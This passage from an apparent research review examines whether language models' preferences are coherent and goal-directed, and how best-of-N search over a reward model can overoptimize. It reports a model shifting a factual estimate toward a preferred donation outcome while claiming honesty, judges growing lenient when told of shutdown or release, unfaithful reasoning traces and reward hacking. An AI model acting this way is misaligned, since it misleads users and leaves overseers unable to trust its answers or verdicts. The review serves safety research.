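Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and helped the smallest most. It made little difference to Nemotron and Claude, and GLM did worse with it. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

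This test is harder to pass than fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices. A fitted function may put the outcomes in any order that predicts the choices, even one that ranks a severe recession above a mild one, whereas the ladder sets in advance which version should rank higher. Occasional odd answers also affect the result much more. They would lower the accuracy of a utility fit by only a few points, but if each of the six steps up a ladder had an 8% chance of going the wrong way, independently of the others, only 61% of the curves would pass.

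A curve can fail without any preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses step 4 over the fixed outcome 18 times out of 20, and step 5 only 17 times. The curve falls between the two steps, although the model clearly prefers both to the fixed outcome.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Knowing the step also helped predict held-out choices on about 95% of the ladders. The models' preferences therefore mostly followed the order of the steps, with many local reversals. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighboring steps may have been too similar for the models to tell apart.

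The test is too easy in one respect, because a model that ignored every improvement would produce flat curves and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves and the fewest with a detectable trend, so some of its lead may come from insensitivity to the changes.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found even less order when they asked models to make trade-offs. They told eight models to maximize their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, choosing 3 would bring something unwelcome, such as shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 would earn the model free time. A model that cared about these consequences should give up points once the consequences became large enough. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a meaningful pattern of this kind, and 26 showed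 no trade-off at all. However, a model that always chose 3 may have been following the instruction to maximize points.

### Tasks that models choose and then perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then started the task. Some choices were between questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and others were between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers stopped the GDPval answers after 300 tokens, but they did not tell the models this beforehand.

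On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51), with choices further from an even split. Preferences among the GDPval tasks also became stronger with capability. Cycles fell on those tasks too, but the trend largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favored whichever option came first or second. The correlation was then −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. They prefer to keep those models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but a model may have fewer cycles because it stopped favoring one position, without its preferences among tasks becoming more orderly.

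Another experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For answers of the same length, most models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the paper's estimates, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

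Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by training, since developers want models to do tedious work. They could not tell where the preferences came from because they had no versions of the models from before that training.

These choices determined what the model did next, which makes them better evidence of pursuit than answers to a questionnaire. The researchers compare their design to economics experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison works only if the outcome matters to the model, since a model that does not mind sorting words loses nothing by picking the longer list. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which leaves open whether the model chooses a task because of what will follow or out of learned habit.

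### Outcomes as rewards for good work

If a model wanted some outcomes more than others, it might work harder to bring them about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They first had each model choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. Most of the outcomes involved saving lives, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of one religion. The utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued sub-Saharan Africans much more than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

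The fitted utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, unlike the uneven curves that Ajayi and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because recognizing that 60 pandas are more than 10 is easier than judging a change in quality, and fitting a utility function smooths out occasional odd answers.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompts described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two entries by the same model for the same task, one for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing the outcomes. They judged 8,400 pairs and called more than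 half ties, which the researchers left out.

Entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the remaining comparisons on average, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Chance would give 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

On its own, this result could mean that the models cannot vary the quality of their work, or that the judges cannot see the difference. The researchers checked by changing other parts of the prompt:

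| Prompts compared | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The appeal added about 66 words to the average failure report, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two.

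What a model's success would bring about can also affect its work. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. The researchers chose the harmful causes themselves rather than taking them from the models' rankings. Developers had probably trained models to avoid these causes, so the result may reflect that training.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the main result. Larger gaps in utility did not steadily raise the win rate, although the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest rate, at 57.3%. The models were capable of better work, since the entries they wrote after an appeal for effort easily beat their ordinary ones, but their entries for high-ranked outcomes were no better than ordinary. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

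The interval is consistent with a small effect, up to 3.6 points above chance, less than a seventh of the effect of the direct appeal. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost. Training may also have taught models to do good work for every user. A human translator who cares deeply about pandas may translate a contract just as carefully no matter who benefits. Above all, the experiment measured quality, so it cannot rule out an effect on choices. A model that ranks people by nationality might not write better essays to save the people it ranks highest, but it could still favor them if asked to allocate medical aid.

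### The same preferences in advice and in work

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured choices and effort in the same five frontier models. Each model compared every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, 2,556 pairs in total. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the model which of two entities to donate to.

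The advice followed the models' preferences closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the entities low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But asking which entity a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one deserves a donation, so a model could answer both questions from the same learned associations. The user also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own view.

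To measure effort, the researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. One model's accuracy, for example, rose from 88.9% when its least preferred entities would benefit to 89.5% when its most preferred would.

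Preferences had no detectable effect on success in longer tasks, in which models used software tools to find information or solve security puzzles. This part of the study used only ten entities for each model, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may stop their preferences from affecting their work, in which case the effects might reappear in models with less of that training. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which affect what a model recommends but do not make it try harder. The researchers think their results mostly reflect such associations. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and did not test whether any model was secretly planning towards a goal.

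### Answers that change with their consequences

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that the consequences of a model's answer can change that answer even when the user wants accuracy. In one test, a user asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet with a friend. A donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted somewhat towards the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, revised its estimate several times and settled on 36 million. It repeatedly wrote during this process that it would give its honest estimate.

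This comes close to pursuing a goal, since the model seems to have selected its answer for the outcome it would produce. It also sacrificed the accuracy the user had asked for. But the effect depended on a clear contrast between good and bad, which most of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons lacked because even the low-ranked outcome saved a life.

A model's tastes can also affect its answers. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two activities for a group of friends visiting Los Angeles. GPT-5.5 more often chose the activities it had rated highly in other conversations, with a correlation of 0.81. When the researchers gave it a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to almost zero.

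In a more exploratory test, they asked models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The models made more attempts for recipients they favored. This is evidence that preferences can affect effort, but persistence differs from essay quality because the model has to choose again after each error whether to continue.

### How far these distinctions explain the disagreement

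The best evidence that preferences predict some kinds of behavior better than others comes from Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted advice almost perfectly and accuracy hardly at all. They used the same models and entities throughout, so differences between models or outcomes cannot explain the contrast. The other experiments mostly fit this pattern. Rankings predicted behavior when a model had to choose a task, a number or whether to try again, but had little effect when it had a single task and only the quality of its work could vary.

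The distinction does not explain why Ajayi and colleagues disagree with Mazeika and colleagues, since their disagreement is about stated choices alone. They differ because one set of tests is stricter than the other. One set of choices can also fail to predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared choices in 15 standard tests of preferences with play in three games where a player's own gain could conflict with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences from the tests did not consistently predict play. But a model of preferences and decision errors fitted to one game predicted the others with some success, so the play had some stable structure that the tests missed.

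The results of Wang and colleagues and of Betley and colleagues best support the view that coherence is evidence of goals. The choices models carried out became more orderly as the models became more capable, at least on the questions tested, and some models changed their answers to bring about a better outcome. Zhou and Ackerman's result favors the view that coherence doesn't indicate whether a model pursues goals. Their models were able to act and ranked outcomes in a very orderly way, but the prospect of a high-ranked outcome didn't noticeably motivate them to do better work. Ajayi and colleagues also weaken the case for goals, by showing that there is less coherence to explain.

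None of these groups checked whether models with higher coherence scores also act on their preferences more. Zhou and Ackerman could have learned little about this from their data, because every model had an accurate utility fit and none showed a reliable effect. If coherent models often fail to act on their rankings, a high score should barely change a researcher's estimate of how likely a model is to pursue a goal, by the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

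The view that optimization makes a ranking dangerous doesn't require a model to be highly coherent or to try harder for what it ranks highly. If a million people followed the donation advice that Slama and colleagues studied, a great deal of money would go to the entities the models rank highest, even if the models made no extra effort to benefit them.

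## How to tell a system that pursues from one that only ranks

Even a script that counts letters has perfectly coherent preferences, so coherence can't show whether a system pursues a goal. Researchers have proposed testing whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, how well a goal predicts its behavior, and whether it searches for options that meet an objective. These tests mostly indicate that a frozen reward model, one whose weights no longer change, pursues no goal, but one of them can make it look as if it does.

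### Changing what the actions cause

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

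The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the other way. Going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The experimenters can then check whether the mouse cares about its position apart from the cheese by giving it cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice.

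A frozen reward model doesn't adapt in this way. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign in the training code by mistake, so that training makes high-scoring responses rarer. A system that knew about the mistake and was trying to make good responses common would reverse its scores. The reward model gives every response the same score as before.

Retraining complicates this. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. They treat reinforcement learning the same way: the training process is an agent, while a finished policy with fixed weights generally isn't. They add that finding goal-directed behavior often requires including the process that created a system,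 because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

If raters began to prefer shorter answers, retraining would change a reward model's scores. The reward model and its training process together are therefore an agent by this definition, with the goal of predicting the raters accurately. But retraining on the same comparisons wouldn't correct for the reversed sign, because the loss doesn't depend on what the policy does with the scores. A developer who noticed the mistake would fix it, but that only shows that the developer has goals.

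Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows its advice. The critic's utility is −(actual reward − predicted reward)², so it aims to predict accurately. They warn against judging the whole system by the critic alone, because a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world, when the actor and critic together are. The same warning applies to a reward model and the policy trained on its scores.

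### Predicting behavior from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For one choice among n options, it is the largest value, over all β, of the average of

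log p(choice) − log(1/n),

where p gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β describes how reliably an imagined agent picks the better option. At zero it picks at random. MEG is therefore how much better the goal predicts the behavior than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the average log probability of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

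MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is zero for any utility function it cannot affect. A reward model scores a response after the policy has written it, so the score cannot change the response. The reward model's MEG is therefore zero for a utility function that values the responses the model scores highly.

MEG can also be calculated for a utility function that gives 1 when the reward model scores the rater's chosen response higher, and 0 otherwise. If each pair of responses has one fixed label and the reward model agrees with 80% of the labels, the calculation is the same as for the mouse, and MEG is 0.19. It would be 0.10 at 72% agreement, the figure for InstructGPT's reward models, and 0.69 at perfect agreement. By this measure, a reward model is somewhat goal-directed toward matching its labels, but not at all toward the responses it ranks highest.

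This result is awkward because any accurate predictor, including a thermometer, would get a similar one. The frozen model also doesn't adjust when its labels change. If the raters reversed all their choices, it would agree with only 20% of them, but MEG would still be 0.19, because the measure gives the same score for consistently missing a target as for consistently hitting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.19. They also suggest that checking how behavior changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones. It would here, because the model's scores don't change when the labels do.

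The MEG of zero for highly ranked responses depends on which variables the researcher includes. Suppose the causal diagram also covers the policy's training, where a high score makes similar responses more common. If the reward model gives high scores to good responses and low scores to bad ones 80% of the time, the hypothesis that it is trying to make good responses common helps predict its scores, and its MEG is 0.19, even though the network hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and say it measures the evidence those variables provide. At the extreme, any deterministic system has the highest possible MEG toward its own outputs if the utility function is flexible enough. They make a similar complaint about the method of Kenton and colleagues, which finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another diagram of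 the same mouse.

### Looking for a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't optimize anything itself.

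A reward model's scores are something close to an explicit objective, but it does not search for responses that meet it.

A network that produces scores can still contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which estimates the value of an action by planning through a tree of imagined future states. A reward model asked to score a chess move might in principle learn to look for the opponent's best reply. It would then count as an optimizer, but it would be searching through chess moves, not the effects of its scores. So finding a search inside a system doesn't show that the system is trying to change anything outside itself.

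Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training might produce an internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the system will face N situations that each need a different strategy. Building a system that does x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the training bits. The optimization available in each situation is then

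(P − f(x)) / N + x.

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, if each bit of internal search takes ten bits of training, search is worthwhile when there are more than ten situations. Reward models judge answers to widely varied prompts, which by this reasoning favors search. They also have to predict human judgment, and Hubinger and colleagues speculate that doing this well might require a process with motives of its own. But a reward model scores each answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which leaves little time to search. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

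### Whether goals can be measured at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

One difficulty is saying exactly what the goal is. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it feeling hungry. Likewise, the supposed goal of InstructGPT's reward model could be to agree with people in general, with the 40 or so contractors who ranked the responses, or with the particular choices those contractors made. These goals may predict the model's scores about equally well on the training data.

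Some of their other examples are less convincing. They imagine a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and object that every mouse there is rated equally goal-directed. But MEG gives all these mice zero, which is a reasonable score when their behavior contains no evidence. Two mice racing for the same cheese are a bigger problem, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

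Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse could find cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned.

Classifiers do better with a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned copies of a language model on math problems. To imitate rare and frequent rewards, they had some copies learn from only one random token in each text and others from every token. A classifier trained on the activations could still tell the two kinds apart after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. However, the experiment assumes, but does not test, that learning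 from rare rewards makes a model more goal-directed.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even if goals are only an observer's interpretation, a formal measure at least makes that interpretation explicit by stating which candidate goals it considers. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that behavior alone is not enough to identify a system's goals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes. When a maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves. The model's moves broadly fitted this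 map. With such a map, a researcher can ask whether a wrong move came from a different goal or from a mistake about where things were.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

### Choosing the top-scoring response

Adding a best-of-N program to a reward model changes the result of all three tests. The combined system searches through responses using an explicit objective, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, although a developer wrote the search and training did not produce it. If no scores tie, the system's MEG toward a high score is log N, which is 0 for one response, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen.

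The program also passes Kenton and colleagues' test, in the same way as the actor that follows a critic's advice. If a developer swaps in a different reward model, the program immediately chooses different responses, without retraining. But it would not change its choices if the responses it picked began to harm users, so its goal is a high score rather than helpfulness.

### Reasoning before scoring

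Some generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They select each word from many possibilities and can use what they have already written as working memory. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory and extra computing time to make internal search easier to learn. A reward model of this kind could list possible faults in an answer, check each one and reconsider its verdict.

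A scalar reward model's score might change if someone added a sentence about the effects of its scores to the prompt, but the model has no opportunity to work out what follows from that sentence. A judge that reasons could work this out and change its verdict to bring about a different result. Researchers can therefore run a version of the test by Kenton and colleagues on a judge with frozen weights by telling it that its verdicts now have different effects.

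Developers can also train a judge by reinforcement learning. In a simple setup, the reward is 1 when the judge's verdict matches a known label and 0 otherwise. Training then favors reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. The label is fixed before the judge starts, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to any policy afterwards. As with a scalar reward model, the judge and its training process together pursue agreement with the labels.

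Changing the judge's reward would matter more than its reasoning does. Suppose a developer rewarded the judge according to how much a policy improved after training on its scores. Training would then select verdicts for their effects on another model, the kind of feedback Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of their predictor's training. The judge might learn to give a mediocre answer a high score because doing so improved the policy. Training a judge only to match labels would not reward this.

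### Do judges change their verdicts to get an outcome?

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether 1,520 answers were safe or unsafe. One of the judges was a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts included a note that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The researchers expected the judges to become more lenient when told about retraining or shutdown, and stricter when told about release.

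On borderline answers to a set of harmful requests, all three judges became more lenient whichever note they saw. The share of answers they called unsafe fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from the reasoning judge when the note said that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the judges were following a habit of avoiding conflict, learned in training, rather than reasoning about consequences.

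These results would also fit a judge trying to help other models. A lenient verdict would spare the judged model from retraining or shutdown, or get it released, so such a judge would be lenient in all three cases. Other results from the same experiment make this less likely. The threat of permanent shutdown had the smallest effect on the borderline answers, 4.3 points on average, compared with 6.4 for retraining and 7.0 for release. On a set of ordinary questions, the judges more often labeled refusals as unsafe after reading the notes, which would have hurt the judged model. On borderline answers from another set of risky requests, one judge did not become more lenient.

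A keyword search of the reasoning judge's 4,560 chains of thought found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. The search also gave no sign that the judge was working towards an outcome, although a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence it.

Verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to outcomes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found that more detailed prompts made judges stricter. Changing the model shifted leniency by 23 percentage points on average, while increasing reasoning effort affected neither leniency nor accuracy. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that information about earlier scores distorted judges' own scores. Asking one judge to reason step by step did not reduce the effect.

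None of these experiments shows a judge seeking an outcome. They used language models instructed to act as judges, so they leave open what reinforcement learning on judging itself would do. The better evidence that a model's assessments can depend on their consequences is still the test in which Betley and colleagues tied estimates of giraffe spots to donations. A similar test for judges would reverse the consequences in half the trials, so that a verdict of "safe" got the judged model shut down. A judge that was protecting other models should become stricter in those trials, while one that grows lenient whenever the stakes are high should not.

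## What happens when a policy is optimized against the ranking

A scalar reward model has no goal, but searching for responses that it scores highly can still produce terrible ones. This can happen even if the policy, unlike the actor in Turner's argument, is not trying to get high scores. The search selects responses by their scores, even when those scores are wrong, so as the search intensifies, more of the top scores result from the reward model's errors.

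### A worked example

Suppose a policy's ordinary responses have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. One response in 1,000, such as confident but dangerous medical advice, has a flaw that makes it worth −5. The reward model gives these flawed responses a score of 2, above every ordinary response. A best-of-N program then picks the highest-scoring of N responses.

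If none of the N responses has the flaw, which has probability 0.999^N, the program returns the best ordinary response, worth N/(N+1) on average. Otherwise it returns a flawed one. The expected true value is therefore

0.999^N × N/(N+1) − 5 × (1 − 0.999^N).

| N | Chance of a flawed response | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
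| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −2.79 |

Every row uses the same ranking, and only the amount of search changes. The average score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at N = 12. From N = 87 on, the user would be better off with the first response the policy wrote.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. The reward model ranks a random pair incorrectly only when exactly one of the two responses has the flaw, so it gets 99.8% of pairs right, far more than InstructGPT's reward models did.

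Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N has this weakness in general. They measure a reward model's error by its average squared size over the policy's responses, ε². In the worst case, the shortfall in true value grows with √(N × ε²), so increasing N eventually does harm. Their proof, like the example, relies on overrated responses that the policy rarely writes. These responses add little to the average error, but best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely. In the example, N = 1,000 makes a flawed response about 630 times as likely.

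### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Researchers usually measure the amount of search by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. It gives 0 for N = 1, 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. For large N, drawing ten times as many responses adds about 2.3.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that two draws never tie. But a language model can write the same text twice, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula then gives only an upper bound. In one example, a model answers yes or no with equal probability, and the reward model scores yes higher. Best-of-N can at most make the answer always yes, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The formula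 exceeds this by N = 5 and grows without limit as N increases.

For long responses, the formula is usually close to the true divergence. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 100 and δ at one in a billion, that bound is about 0.00002. In the worked example, the flawed responses all tie, so the true divergence at N = 1,000 is 5.88, while the formula gives 5.91.

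### The gold reward model experiment

To test whether real reward models behave like the one in the example, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

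The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. Under the best-of-N curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

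Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

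Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be a lot of optimization for best-of-N and little for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

If quality and errors followed independent bell curves, more search would still raise quality, so the optimizer's curse would not explain the fall. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it. For example, if the longer responses that raters compare tend to be better, a proxy may learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so even when answers become tediously long.

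The experiment probably misses part of the problem. The gold reward model is another neural network, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between its scores and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also think their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Under their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

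Their argument treats optimization as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve. The best of m draws lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean on average, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about any others. If a fraction p of responses would suit a given prompt, only about 2pM of those compared are useful for it. Separately, a policy that moves by a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

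gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Suppose a developer has 150,000 comparisons and p is 1%. The logarithm is then about 8. Raising K from 2 to 8 raises the ceiling from 2σ to 4σ, but raising K further has no effect. To double the ceiling again, the developer would need about four quadrillion comparisons.

The experiments tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used for best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192. With error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the proxies' peak gold scores, meaning the highest each reached at any N. It explained about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. The experiments did not include human labels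 or actual reinforcement learning, though a calculation that imitated the ideal result of reinforcement learning gave similar fits.

The law suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). In best-of-N, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify drawing about ten times as many responses. Collecting more data helps modestly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

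But this K is not necessarily a safe amount of optimization, because Aouad and colleagues bound the possible gain but not the possible loss, and nobody knows p for a real system. Even a reward model trained on millions of comparisons could overrate one terrible response in 1,000, and best-of-N would then peak at N = 12. A developer can use their law to judge when more search has stopped being worthwhile, but still needs an independent check on quality to know whether the search has already done harm.

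### When the decline does not happen

Some errors are harmless no matter how extensive the search is. Adding a constant to every score does not change which response best-of-N returns. Wahi (2026) uses this case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* to show that an imperfect score does not by itself lead to a decline. Even large errors on individual responses can be harmless. If the reward model in the worked example gave the flawed responses a score of −1 instead of their true value of −5, it would overrate them by four points but still rank them last. Average true value would then climb towards 1 as N increased.

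*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the true-value curve for best-of-N has at most one turning point. The curve can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last shape can occur if fairly high-scoring responses are poor but the very highest-scoring ones are good. The abstract describes a rise and then a fall as inevitable, but the theorem allows all four shapes.

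The true reward changes direction at most once as the number of responses, N, increases, which makes the best N easier to find. The researchers take a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores and solve for the N beyond which more responses stop helping. In one test, they made a proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50, choosing at random with a carefully tuned preference for high scores gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the highest-scoring response. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, it was best not to select by score at all.

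### Errors with heavy tails

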